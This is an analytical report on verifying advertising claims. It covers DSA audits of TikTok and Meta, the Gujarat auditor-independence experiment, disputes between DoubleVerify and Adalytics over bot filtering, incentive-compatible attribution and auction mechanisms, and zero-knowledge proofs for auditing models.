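Of the 148 disclosed and undisclosed ads shown to the younger beauty account, 136 (92 per cent) were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 (6 per cent) for the other two minors. The profiling effect was therefore 86 percentage points. It was 84 points for the younger fitness account and 93 for the younger gaming account. For adults' formal ads, which TikTok is allowed to target using profiling, the effects were only 10 to 16 points.

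Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's formal ads comply with the ban on profiling minors. The results are consistent with this, but 28 ads are too few to establish it. The younger fitness account received no formal ads at all. Three of the younger gaming account's seven formal ads were about gaming, compared with two of the other minors' 21. The team found this difference just significant. An exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a probability of about 8 per cent that so many matches would occur by chance.

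The evidence that profiling shapes the other commercial videos is much stronger, but it does not show that TikTok favours them over ordinary videos. The accounts liked and saved everything on one topic, so the recommender would have filled their feeds with that topic anyway, including influencers' ads. Real teenagers have several interests, so the effect on them may be smaller. Some of the "undisclosed ads" may also be from creators who praised a product without being paid.

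None of this appears to break the Digital Services Act. The law requires TikTok to give creators a way to label commercial posts, and TikTok does. It does not require TikTok to find the posts that creators leave unlabelled. Creators who hide advertising may be violating separate consumer laws. Solarova and colleagues want the EU to define advertising by its commercial purpose, make platforms detect missing labels and extend the ban on profiling minors to influencers' ads. They also want the yearly audits to include tests like theirs.

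### What each audit could detect

KPMG and the researchers examined TikTok about a year and a half apart, so their findings cannot confirm or contradict each other. They also looked for different things. KPMG had to check TikTok against its legal duties, and an influencer's unlabelled lipstick video does not breach any of TikTok's duties on advertising. The researchers started from what a 16-year-old would see, so they counted that video too.

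The researchers could not see inside TikTok's system, so they inferred profiling from the topics of the ads. They would have missed any profiling based on something else, such as how much a teenager's family seems to spend. With the access the law provides, an auditor could check which personal data the ad system receives about minors, and could count the ads shown to every minor in the EU over a whole year instead of those shown to three accounts over ten days.

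Both approaches left out children who lie about their age. The researchers gave TikTok the age that the test required for each account, and EY relied on the ages that Meta's users had given. An outsider could create an account for a 14-year-old who claims to be 19, but estimating how many such children a platform treats as adults would require the platform's internal data.

The law allows auditors to combine the two approaches. The European Commission's rules list data scraping and adversarial testing on the live platform among the possible methods. Auditors must test an algorithm if they have reasonable doubts about compliance, and otherwise decide for themselves whether a test is necessary. Simulated users cannot fully replace the existing audits, which also cover matters such as security and complaints handling. Solarova and colleagues concede that tests like theirs are technically demanding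 and often hard to replicate.

### Enforcement on ad archives and data access

Outside researchers depend on the law's transparency rules as well as on their own tests. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first time it had found a platform in breach of the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X's ad archive was not transparent enough and access to it was unreliable, which prevented researchers from using it to look for threats. X had also made it hard for researchers to obtain data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive.

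X responded with a plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. EUbusiness's *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X promised to make the archive faster and easier to search, add more information about each ad and let other software query the archive directly. X also agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop prohibiting them from scraping it.

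X must then submit an external audit of these changes and carry out any recommendations. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had advised in June that the plan was insufficient because its audit arrangements were inadequate. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X had to take into account. X has until about mid-January 2027 to make the changes, so it is too early to say whether the fine has produced a usable archive.

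The Commission is also working on technical guidelines for all the large platforms' archives. In November 2026 it asked for evidence by 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). TikTok had opened its archive more than three years earlier. In October the EU opened a pilot archive for political ads under a separate regulation. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that it will record how much each ad cost and where the money came from, though using it is voluntary for now.

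The Commission has also begun to act against harmful ads. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, says that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram were shown billions of times in the EU. Large platforms must assess such risks every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta did neither properly, and the risk remained largely unchanged across its first four annual assessments. Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, and a fine could reach 6 per cent of Meta's worldwide annual turnover.

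The yearly audits also cover these risk assessments. If the Commission confirms its finding, anyone will be able to check Meta's published audit reports to see whether its auditors had raised the same problem.

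## Who pays the auditor and what independence requires

Meta pays Guidehouse, and under the Digital Services Act every large platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The best evidence on how this arrangement affects an auditor's honesty comes from a two-year experiment with factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors, then checked the auditors' readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

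### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Under the original rules, a factory hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The rules included safeguards. An auditor could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row (the Digital Services Act allows ten), needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing a false report.

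Regulators, factories and even the auditors agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. At such low prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The quarter of auditors whose readings differed most from the colleges' earned $700 per audit, while the most accurate half earned $1,050.

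Towards the end, the colleges re-checked some plants under the old system. About 56 per cent of their readings met the legal limit, but the auditors had reported that about 85 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. For soot and dust, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the full limit, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5.

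Some audit firms worked under both systems. At plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. The improvement therefore cannot be due only to more honest firms joining the new system.

The factories responded to honest audits by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network. The dirtiest plants accounted for the fall, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator used its powers, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to fear the consequences. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under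 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state in 2015. J-PAL explains that software now makes the match, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence it. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed. Platforms could also keep paying for their audits if someone else chose the auditor and set the fee.

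### What advertising can borrow from the experiment

The experiment is a reason to doubt that formal independence rules are enough. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could keep a client and threatened to punish false reports, yet auditors still falsified readings, because a factory could always hire someone more lenient. A platform can also replace a strict auditor. Nothing suggests that EY, KPMG or Guidehouse has invented results, and large firms have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to matter more in markets with only a few auditors, but say recent American history suggests that reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

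Random assignment would be harder in advertising than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. Advertising has only a few very large platforms, and few firms could audit them. An auditor also needs time to learn a complicated system. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

The re-checks worked because an engineer could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. A second auditor of an advertising system can similarly recount clicks, recalculate a price or buy another pair of ads. But whether a platform identifies minors with "reasonable accuracy" is a judgement, and a second auditor could honestly disagree with the first.

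Audits of carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their emissions, show how much an audit can depend on the auditor's judgement. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports that Cynthia Giles, a former adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, counted over 100 judgements in a single audit. Giles and the law professor Cary Coglianese blame financial incentives and "unconscious bias" for auditors' failure to check these projects properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). The auditors' trade body rejects this, as Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reports. If an auditor slightly favours the client in each of 100 judgements, a re-check may find nothing clearly false.

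The experiment also doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as accuracy affected their pay, which suggests that this change helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, auditors who received more money but faced no re-checks could keep it without reporting more accurately. A regulator that assigned auditors to platforms at random and changed nothing else might therefore see less improvement than it expected.

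### The firms that advertisers hire

Advertisers already pay for some checks themselves. The two best-known verification firms are DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science. Marketing Dive describes DoubleVerify's work as making sure that impressions are valid (seen by people, not bots), viewable and next to suitable content. None of these checks shows whether the ad caused a sale.

Most of DoubleVerify's money comes from advertisers, which gives it more independence from platforms than Guidehouse has from Meta. In the third quarter of 2026, it received $117.6 million from advertisers checking impressions before buying them and $69.1 million from measuring ads (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). The remaining $18.9 million, about 9 per cent of the total, came from platforms and publishers checking their own advertising space.

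DoubleVerify mostly charges a fixed fee per thousand ads, which averaged under 8 cents in 2025, so its income rises when its clients buy more ads. Advertisers can leave if they think it misses too many bots, but they usually hire it because they cannot count the bots themselves.

The firm also depends on the companies it measures. Its chief executive, Mark Zagorski, tells shareholders in DoubleVerify's *2025 Annual Report* that its data comes from "contracted relationships with leading platforms". A platform that supplies data under a contract can influence what the verifier sees, and a verifier that got into a dispute with an important platform would risk losing data its product uses. An advertiser who hires DoubleVerify to measure ads on Facebook or TikTok gets a separate analysis, but some of the data may come from the platform.

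DoubleVerify also sells tools that it then has to judge. It owns Scibids, software that decides how much to bid for ads, and in 2025 it bought Rockerbox, whose software attributes sales to particular ads. The slogan on its annual report is "Verify. Optimize. Prove." One of its YouTube products combines Scibids with DoubleVerify's checks, and the company says the product lowers the cost of "quality media" by 20 to 30 per cent.

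DoubleVerify helps decide which impressions count as good, so it could lower the measured cost of good impressions by relaxing its standard. Suppose an advertiser spends $10,000 on a million impressions and DoubleVerify classes 800,000 of them as good. Good impressions then cost $12.50 per thousand. If DoubleVerify classed all million as good, the cost would fall to $10, an apparent saving of 20 per cent, even though the same people had seen the same ads. There is no sign that DoubleVerify has done this, but an advertiser would need a measurement from another firm to rule it out.

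Ownership is changing too. Nielsen, whose television ratings the Media Rating Council has questioned, agreed in 2026 to buy DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion, according to TheWrap's *Nielsen to Acquire DoubleVerify for Over $2 Billion*. DoubleVerify's shareholders approved the sale on 29 October, and the company expects to complete it by the first quarter of 2027. The investment firm Novacap had already taken Integral Ad Science private for $1.9 billion, according to AdExchanger's *Nielsen Is Acquiring DoubleVerify For $2.15 Billion*. Rijo notes that DoubleVerify will stop publishing its accounts after the sale. Outsiders will then find it harder to see how much of its income comes from platforms, or from tools such as Scibids.

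### Adalytics and the bots

Adalytics, a small American research company founded by Krzysztof Franaszek, is the best-known critic of these firms. In November 2023 it accused Google of putting search ads on other companies' websites, including pages with pornographic, pirated and sanctioned material. Google denied the findings, according to Rijo (2026, *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*). An outsider can confirm that an ad appeared on a particular page, but only Google knows how many such ads it showed and what advertisers paid for them.

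On 28 March 2025 Adalytics published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a 240-page study. Some brands were paying millions of dollars a year for *pre-bid* filters, which are supposed to recognise a bot before the advertiser bids to show it an ad. Several had asked Adalytics to examine their records, which suggested that they had still paid for ads shown to bots.

For the study, Adalytics used records from three sets of harmless bots that visit websites for purposes such as research and security. One set came from the HTTP Archive, another from the security service URLScan.io and the third from a company that Adalytics does not name. Together the records covered more than two million websites over more than seven years. Some of the bots identify themselves as bots to every site they visit, so they should be easy for a filter to catch.

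The bots had recorded the ads they received, including the underlying code. Adalytics searched this code for the names of advertisers, exchanges and verification firms. It found, for example, US Navy ads whose code referred to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service but which had still reached self-declared bots running in Google's data centres. It also examined how Integral Ad Science labels visitors to publishers' websites. In the sample, the firm labelled self-declared bots as human 17 per cent of the time, and other bots as human 77 per cent of the time.

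DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had ignored the second half of its service, a *post-serve* check that runs after an ad has appeared. This check removes ordinary bots from the number of impressions the advertiser pays for, and flags more sophisticated ones so that the advertiser can ask for a refund. DoubleVerify called the study's central claims inaccurate, according to Adgully's *DoubleVerify slams Adalytics report, Calls claims "Inaccurate" on GIVT billing*. MediaPost reported that the Media Rating Council made a similar criticism, saying that the industry normally filters bots after ads appear and has good reasons for doing so. Integral Ad Science also disputed the findings.

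This argument mixed two questions, whether the pre-bid filters worked as buyers expected and whether advertisers paid for the bot impressions. On the first, AdExchanger's *Verification providers missed easy to spot bots, says Adalytics. What went wrong* found that The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying service, had described the tools in a way that led a buyer to expect them to block declared bots in real time, while Amazon and another company made no such promise about their buying tools. On the second, AdExchanger's *Adalytics* concluded that the answer was unclear. If DoubleVerify's reply is correct, it settles the question about payment but not whether advertisers got the pre-bid filter they had paid for.

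The study also cannot show how often DoubleVerify's filter fails. DoubleVerify claims that it stops 99 per cent of ordinary bot impressions before the bid. If bots created 500 million opportunities to show an ad, a filter that good would still let through 5 million, and a researcher who collected only the ads that bots received would find plenty of examples. To calculate a failure rate, the researcher would also need to count the ads that the filter blocked. The figures for Integral Ad Science are more informative because they give a rate, although they describe labels on visits to publishers' sites, not advertisers' bills.

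### The lawsuits

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025 for defamation and false advertising, among other things. It alleges that at least 62 of the study's 115 screenshots of ads from supposed DoubleVerify customers had no apparent connection to the company. It also says it checked every relevant impression it could identify in its records and found that it had removed each one from the bill or flagged it for a refund. Adalytics calls the suit an attempt to shut down constitutionally protected criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. It also told the court that it had never said DoubleVerify's customers paid for specific ads shown to bots, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*.

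On 27 April 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang let most of the case proceed. Tushnet (2026) explains in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor* that DoubleVerify's case is largely that the disputed statements together falsely imply that its customers regularly pay for bots. DoubleVerify does not claim that most of the statements are literally false. The judge considered the alleged implication plausible, and noted that Adalytics had allegedly sent a draft to journalists but never asked DoubleVerify for comment. But he did not find the evidence of intent "overly compelling". At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not settle whether Adalytics was wrong.

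Shareholders filed a class action against DoubleVerify on 22 May 2025, and it was still open that July (Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, 2025). In another suit, shareholders allege that the company overbilled customers for impressions shown to declared bots, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*. DoubleVerify (2026) told investors in August that it did not expect any of its legal proceedings to have a material effect on its business.

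### Who checks Adalytics

Adalytics audited DoubleVerify from the outside in the bot study, but it had a commercial interest in the result. It sells its own ad-checking service, and the court treated the two companies as competitors. In February 2025 Adalytics said on its website that it published research partly to "attract new clientele". Finding a serious fault in other firms' products is good advertising for Adalytics, as a low bot count is for DoubleVerify.

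Other researchers could repeat part of the work because the HTTP Archive publishes its data, but they cannot check the unnamed company's records or the clients' invoices. DoubleVerify's defence is even harder to check, because it relies on DoubleVerify's own records of what it removed from bills. An advertiser could settle the matter for its own campaigns by comparing a log of every impression with the final invoice, after refunds. A court could also order both sides to produce their records.

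Adalytics has since begun working with a company in the industry it investigates. On 9 September 2026, BidSwitch, an ad exchange owned by Criteo, announced that it would share data with Adalytics. Adalytics will look for suspicious activity, and BidSwitch will review the findings before passing recommendations to the companies that sell ads through it. The two have not disclosed the financial terms. Rijo points out that BidSwitch will decide which findings its partners see. Adalytics's findings from this arrangement will be less independent than its bot study.

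### What a trustworthy verifier needs

The Gujarat experiment is the strongest argument against letting the audited company appoint and pay its auditor. If a company can choose its auditor, lenient firms will tend to win more work, even if none of them lies. The fee must also cover the cost of the work, because an auditor paid $480 cannot afford to run $800 worth of tests. For the carbon market, Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) proposes choosing auditors at random from a qualified pool. The Media Rating Council already selects the accounting firm for each audit, but a platform can avoid an audit by not applying for one.

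A verifier also needs data it can confirm for itself. Otherwise it can calculate correctly from false inputs, as Guidehouse could have done with Meta's files. The engineering colleges took their own samples and arrived unannounced, whereas the ordinary auditors booked their visits, so a factory could have cleaned up beforehand. Researchers who buy ads like any other customer can also test a platform without warning, but they still rely on its delivery reports.

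The verifier should have *a say in the metric*, because good data will not help if it measures the wrong thing. A July 2026 analysis by the Association of National Advertisers and two partners, which Rijo describes, covered ad space on AI-generated websites. The usual checks graded this space as premium more than 70 per cent of the time. It had fewer detected bots than legitimate sites (0.05 per cent of traffic, compared with 0.32 per cent) and slightly more viewable ads, and advertisers paid more for it. A verifier could have measured bots and viewability correctly and still recommended a worthless site. But a verifier allowed to replace the agreed metric could choose one that made its own products look good, so it would be safer to let it report extra measures alongside the agreed one.

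*Competence* prevents honest mistakes. If DoubleVerify is right about the 62 screenshots, Adalytics could have avoided the error by sending DoubleVerify a draft. An auditor of ad systems needs to know how billing works, how to gather evidence and how to calculate uncertainty. But many of Gujarat's auditors falsified their readings even though they had the required scientific qualifications.

An auditor needs *freedom to publish*, because a correct finding is of little use if nobody hears about it. BidSwitch can filter what Adalytics finds, and the Media Rating Council keeps its audit reports confidential. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage publication, especially when a small firm faces a company with annual revenue of $748 million. Freedom to publish can conflict with the need for data, because a platform may share its records only with an auditor who promises secrecy. A reasonable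 compromise would let the platform reply to a draft and remove personal data and trade secrets, but not veto the conclusions.

Auditors should also face a penalty for error. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, the least accurate auditors earned a third less than the most accurate. DoubleVerify's fixed fee per thousand ads contains no such incentive. Lawsuits can punish mistakes, but a platform can sue for defamation only when a verifier is too harsh, and it has no reason to complain about one that is too lenient. Customers, investors or a regulator therefore have to penalize leniency.

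Finally, someone has to check the verifier. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify* reports that the firm found a fraud rate of 0.9 per cent on desktop computers in North America, 48 per cent lower than a year earlier. This is DoubleVerify's own figure, and it could have dropped because fraud fell or because DoubleVerify became worse at detecting it. A verifier's claims about its own work therefore have the same weakness as a platform's self-report.

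Repeating a sample of an auditor's work can be enough to check it. In Gujarat the colleges repeated one reading in five. If each false reading has an independent one-in-five chance of a re-check, an auditor who invents ten has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, chance of escaping every check. For bot filters, a tester could send a known number of harmless bots to websites, record which ones received ads and compare the results with the advertisers' final bills. This would show how often the filter failed and whether advertisers were charged for the failures. Duflo and colleagues warn that, over a longer period, the re-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors, so it would be sensible to change the testers regularly and publish their data.

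### The advertiser and its agency

An advertiser that measures its own results already meets several of these requirements. No platform can fire it, it can choose incremental profit as the metric, and it loses its own money if its measurements are wrong. It also has its own sales records. eBay used these advantages in its experiments on search ads.

Most advertisers have neither eBay's economists nor its number of customers, so their tests are often inconclusive. Large companies have more data, but the manager who buys the ads often also reports how well they worked. A manager whose budget depends on a high return has some of the same temptations as a platform, so it may help to have the finance department control the experiment. Advertisers also have no commercial reason to look for racial skew in an ad that is selling well.

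Advertising agencies can supply the missing skill. They also see many clients' accounts, which helps them notice when a platform changes how it counts. They sometimes challenge the platforms, as Hovaness of Omnicom did by proposing standards for ad auctions. But an agency that charges a percentage of its clients' ad spending has a reason to keep them spending.

An agency charging a 10 per cent fee would earn $5,000 from the shop's $50,000 campaign in the earlier examples. The lift test suggested that the campaign lost $25,000, so the best advice would be to stop or shrink it, and the agency would lose some or all of its fee. Such an agency also has little reason to look for bots, because it would earn its percentage on ads served to them unless someone later removed those impressions from the bill. Adalytics saw declared bots receiving ads bought by many of the largest agency groups, including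 WPP, Publicis and Omnicom. The shop could avoid this conflict of interest by paying one firm to buy its ads and paying another a fixed fee to test whether they work.

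## Making reports checkable without trusting the reporter

Few verifiers combine independence, good data and something to lose if they are wrong, so some researchers try to reduce the need for trust. Their designs either remove the platform's reason to misreport or make the platform produce evidence that outsiders can check.

### When a late click report pays

Last-click attribution, which gives all the credit for a sale to the last ad clicked, depends on accurate click times. Independent measurement firms used to record these times, because a person who clicked an ad for an app passed through the firm's server on the way to the app store. Many systems now send the person straight to the store while the platform reports the click separately, which is faster and better for privacy. An, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Last-Click* that an advertiser who does not control the landing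 page must then rely on the platform alone for the click time.

Suppose someone clicks a game's ad on platform A at 10:40, clicks another on platform B at 10:50 and installs the game at 11:00. If both platforms report honestly, B gets the credit. If A sends all its reports 15 minutes late, its click appears to have happened at 10:55, and A gets the credit instead. Delaying is risky because A does not know when the person will install the game. With a 25-minute delay, A's report would arrive at 11:05, too late to get the credit.

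To see how much damage this can do, take two identical platforms that delay by the same amount, and let *p* be the chance that a platform's report arrives before the install. A platform wins the credit when only its own report arrives in time, which has a probability of p(1 − p), and in half of the cases when both do, which adds p²/2. If it reported promptly instead, it would win at least whenever its rival was late, which has a probability of 1 − p. Both platforms will therefore keep delaying only if

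**p(1 − p) + p²/2 ≥ 1 − p**

This requires *p* to be at least 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Last-click attribution finds the true last click only when both reports arrive in time, which can have a probability as low as 0.586², or 34 per cent. An and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for two identical platforms. If the platforms differ, accuracy can fall almost to zero.

Their alternative, the *Peer-Validated Mechanism*, decides a platform's credit from the other platforms' click times. The platform's own report only has to arrive before the purchase. The advertiser needs the reports and a record of how long before a purchase each platform's clicks usually happen. From that record it works out how often platform A really has the last click, then sets a cut-off time so that platform B's click comes before it exactly that often. A gets the credit if B's click came before the cut-off, and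 the advertiser judges B by A's click in the same way.

Suppose two identical platforms each have the last click half of the time, and half of each platform's clicks happen more than 15 minutes before the install. The cut-off for both is then 15 minutes. In the example, A's click came 20 minutes before the install and B's came 10 minutes before. B gets the credit because A's click was early enough, and A gets none because B's click was too recent. A cannot improve its result by delaying, because its credit depends on B's report.

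An and colleagues prove that a platform can never earn more credit by delaying, whatever the other platforms do, and that its average credit matches its true share of last clicks. With two identical platforms, the mechanism credits the right one 75 per cent of the time, and no other rule that always rewards honest reporting can do better. With two different platforms, it is right at least 70 per cent of the time. With five identical platforms, it is right 46 per cent of the time, while last-click attribution can fall to 16 per cent or lower.

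The mechanism gives odd results for some individual installs. If both clicks came more than 15 minutes before the install, both platforms get full credit, and if both came within 15 minutes of it, neither gets any. Each of these happens a quarter of the time, so the total credit is right on average. But the 75 per cent figure counts the double awards as correct, because the right platform got credit.

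The team also simulated both rules, using click times modelled on real records from four advertising platforms. With two identical platforms, the new mechanism was only 4 percentage points more accurate on average than last-click attribution. Last-click attribution must therefore have been right about 71 per cent of the time, far better than its worst case, even with both platforms delaying their reports. The new mechanism's advantage grew to 30 points with five platforms. An and colleagues did not test the mechanism with a live advertiser. They show that platforms would benefit from delaying reports, but they do not show that any platform does so.

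The guarantee also assumes a platform cares only about its own credit. If A delays its report by six minutes, its click appears to have happened 14 minutes before the install, and B loses the credit. A gains nothing on that sale, but it will profit if the advertiser decides B is performing badly and moves next month's budget to A. A platform might also distort the records the advertiser uses to set the cut-offs. An and colleagues leave both problems for future work. Even with honest reports, the last click may not have caused the sale.

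### A seller that invents a bid

Suppose three advertisers bid $10, $6 and $4 for an ad slot in a second-price auction. The $10 bidder should win and pay $6. But the platform, which sees all the bids, tells the winner that the runner-up bid $9 and collects an extra $3. The winner can't tell that this is false, because a rival could have bid $9, and the losers know only that they lost.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call this a *safe deviation*, meaning the seller breaks the rules in a way that always has an innocent explanation from each bidder's point of view. They cite a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot. They also quote a 2017 trade report that some sellers of online ads raised their minimum prices after the bids came in. The surcharge the FTC alleges at Amazon would have been similarly hard for a single advertiser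 to detect.

An auction is *credible* if the seller cannot profit from any safe deviation. Akbarpour and Li assume that the seller talks to each bidder privately, that only the winner pays and that bidders' valuations are independent. They prove that, under these conditions, no auction that maximises the seller's revenue can be credible, take a single round and let bidders safely bid their full value all at once. The second-price auction has the last two properties but is not credible.

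A first-price auction takes one round and is credible, because the winner knows what it bid and expects to pay exactly that. However, bidders have to guess how much to bid.

An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, is credible, and bidders do not have to guess what others will bid. In the example, one bidder drops out at $4 and another at $6. The seller could pretend that a rival was still bidding and push the price towards $9, but it does not know that the remaining bidder would pay $10. If that bidder's limit were $7, the seller would lose the sale. Akbarpour and Li prove that this risk keeps the seller honest if it has set the best minimum price.

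First-price and ascending auctions are both common, but an ascending auction needs many rounds, and some online ad auctions have to finish within milliseconds. That leaves the first-price auction, which protects only bidders who know their own bids. Where a platform calculates the bid for the advertiser, as Meta does, it controls both the bid and the price, so the advertiser has nothing to check the charge against.

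In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show that even the revenue-maximising first-price auction stops being credible if the seller has private information about its own costs, although an ascending auction still works. They also consider secret deals between the seller and one bidder, pointing out that bidders can verify a public announcement but may have no way to verify that the seller did not approach one of them beforehand.

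A two-round auction can restore credibility. Bidders submit sealed bids in the first round and open them in the second, so the seller would have to invent a rival bid before knowing the real ones. But if every message passes through the seller, the seller can still interfere with them. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) therefore studies auctions in which bidders can send messages to all the participants at once.

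Openness also has a drawback, because rivals can learn from a losing bid how much an advertiser is willing to pay. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, prove that keeping this information private conflicts with making the auction checkable. If a second-price auction hides how far the losing bids fell below the price, and the seller communicates privately with each bidder, the seller can alter the winner's payment without anyone noticing.

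Suspicion of cheating can do harm even if the seller is honest. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) notes that bidders who suspect rigging may bid differently or stay away. It predicts that the problem will be worse in sealed-bid auctions, online auctions and markets with a single seller. A large platform's ad auction often has all three features.

### Proving what a model did

A platform could let anyone check its model by publishing it, but that would give away trade secrets. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used.

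The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of its model and data that no longer matches if either is changed. The company then rewrites the calculation as polynomial equations, which a checker can test at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing if the checker picks a point at random from a billion billion possibilities.

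*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies this to machine learning with a system called ZkAudit. The company commits to its training data and model, and proves, step by step, that training on those data produced that model. An auditor then proposes a calculation. The company runs it on the hidden model and data, and publishes the result with another proof. Anyone can check a proof in about a hundredth of a second. The auditor learns the result and the model's general design, but not its weights or the data.

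The team estimated the cost of several audits from the price of renting cloud computers:

| Question | What the company proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system suppressing an item? | The item's rank, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| Is the system suppressing an item? | The item's rank, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Do the training data include copied work, or favour a group? | A comparison or count across 1,020 pictures | $108 |
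| How would recommendations change with different inputs? | Two complete training runs and a comparison | $8,456 |

The second audit costs 25 times as much as the first because cutting the margin of error to a fifth takes 25 times as many samples. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison makes the proofs look cheaper than they would be for a platform, because the recommendation model was small and trained on about 900,000 film ratings from 6,040 people, while Meta's ad system serves billions.

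Proofs have since become faster and now cover larger models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists a system that can handle Twitter's recommendation model, and reports that the time to prove the output of one well-known image classifier has fallen from 88 seconds to 2.2. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of adapting a language model still takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a similar gap for an older system, which took 147.7 seconds to prove an answer that a model had produced in less than a tenth of a second. But the fastest system that Xia and colleagues list handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (pieces of words) per second on a single graphics processor.

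Ad auctions are so fast that a platform would probably have to show the ad first and prove the calculation later, which it could do for a sample of auctions. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on request, and sampling or trusted hardware for continuous, high-volume work. Trusted hardware is a chip that runs a program in a sealed area and produces a signed record of what it ran. It is much faster than full proofs, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Commercial use of zero-knowledge proofs is limited. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered them for their models' outputs.

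Even a free, instant proof would show only that the company ran a particular calculation on particular inputs, not that the inputs were genuine. In the three-bid auction, the platform could add a fake $9 bid to the real bids of $10, $6 and $4, commit to all four, and produce a valid proof that the second-highest is $9. ZkAudit similarly does not protect against someone tampering with the training data beforehand.

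A proof does not show that the model's objective was a good one. A platform could prove that the model it committed to had chosen every ad correctly, even if that model was finding people who would have bought the product anyway. A platform could also commit to a fair model and use a different one for real users, unless it had to supply proofs for the ads those users saw.

### An interface for auditors

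Paired-ad tests show who received each ad, but not the predictions that helped decide who would receive it. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) proposes that platforms give approved auditors an interface for testing those predictions directly.

To test a job ad, the auditor would recruit volunteers whose sex and qualifications it knew, and upload their account names and the ad, one group at a time. The platform would use the model from its real auctions to score how relevant the ad was to each person, keeping factors such as the time of day the same for everyone. It would then count how many people in each group got each score, add random noise to the counts and return them. The auditor would check whether equally qualified men and women had received similar scores.

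The noise is there because a score can reveal something private. If the platform considers an ad for disability insurance highly relevant to someone, that person may be disabled or caring for someone who is. Imana and colleagues use *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the results:

**chance of a result with the person's data ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × chance of the same result without it**

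The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. With ε = 0.1, including a person can change the chance of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. The noise added to each count then has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 people.

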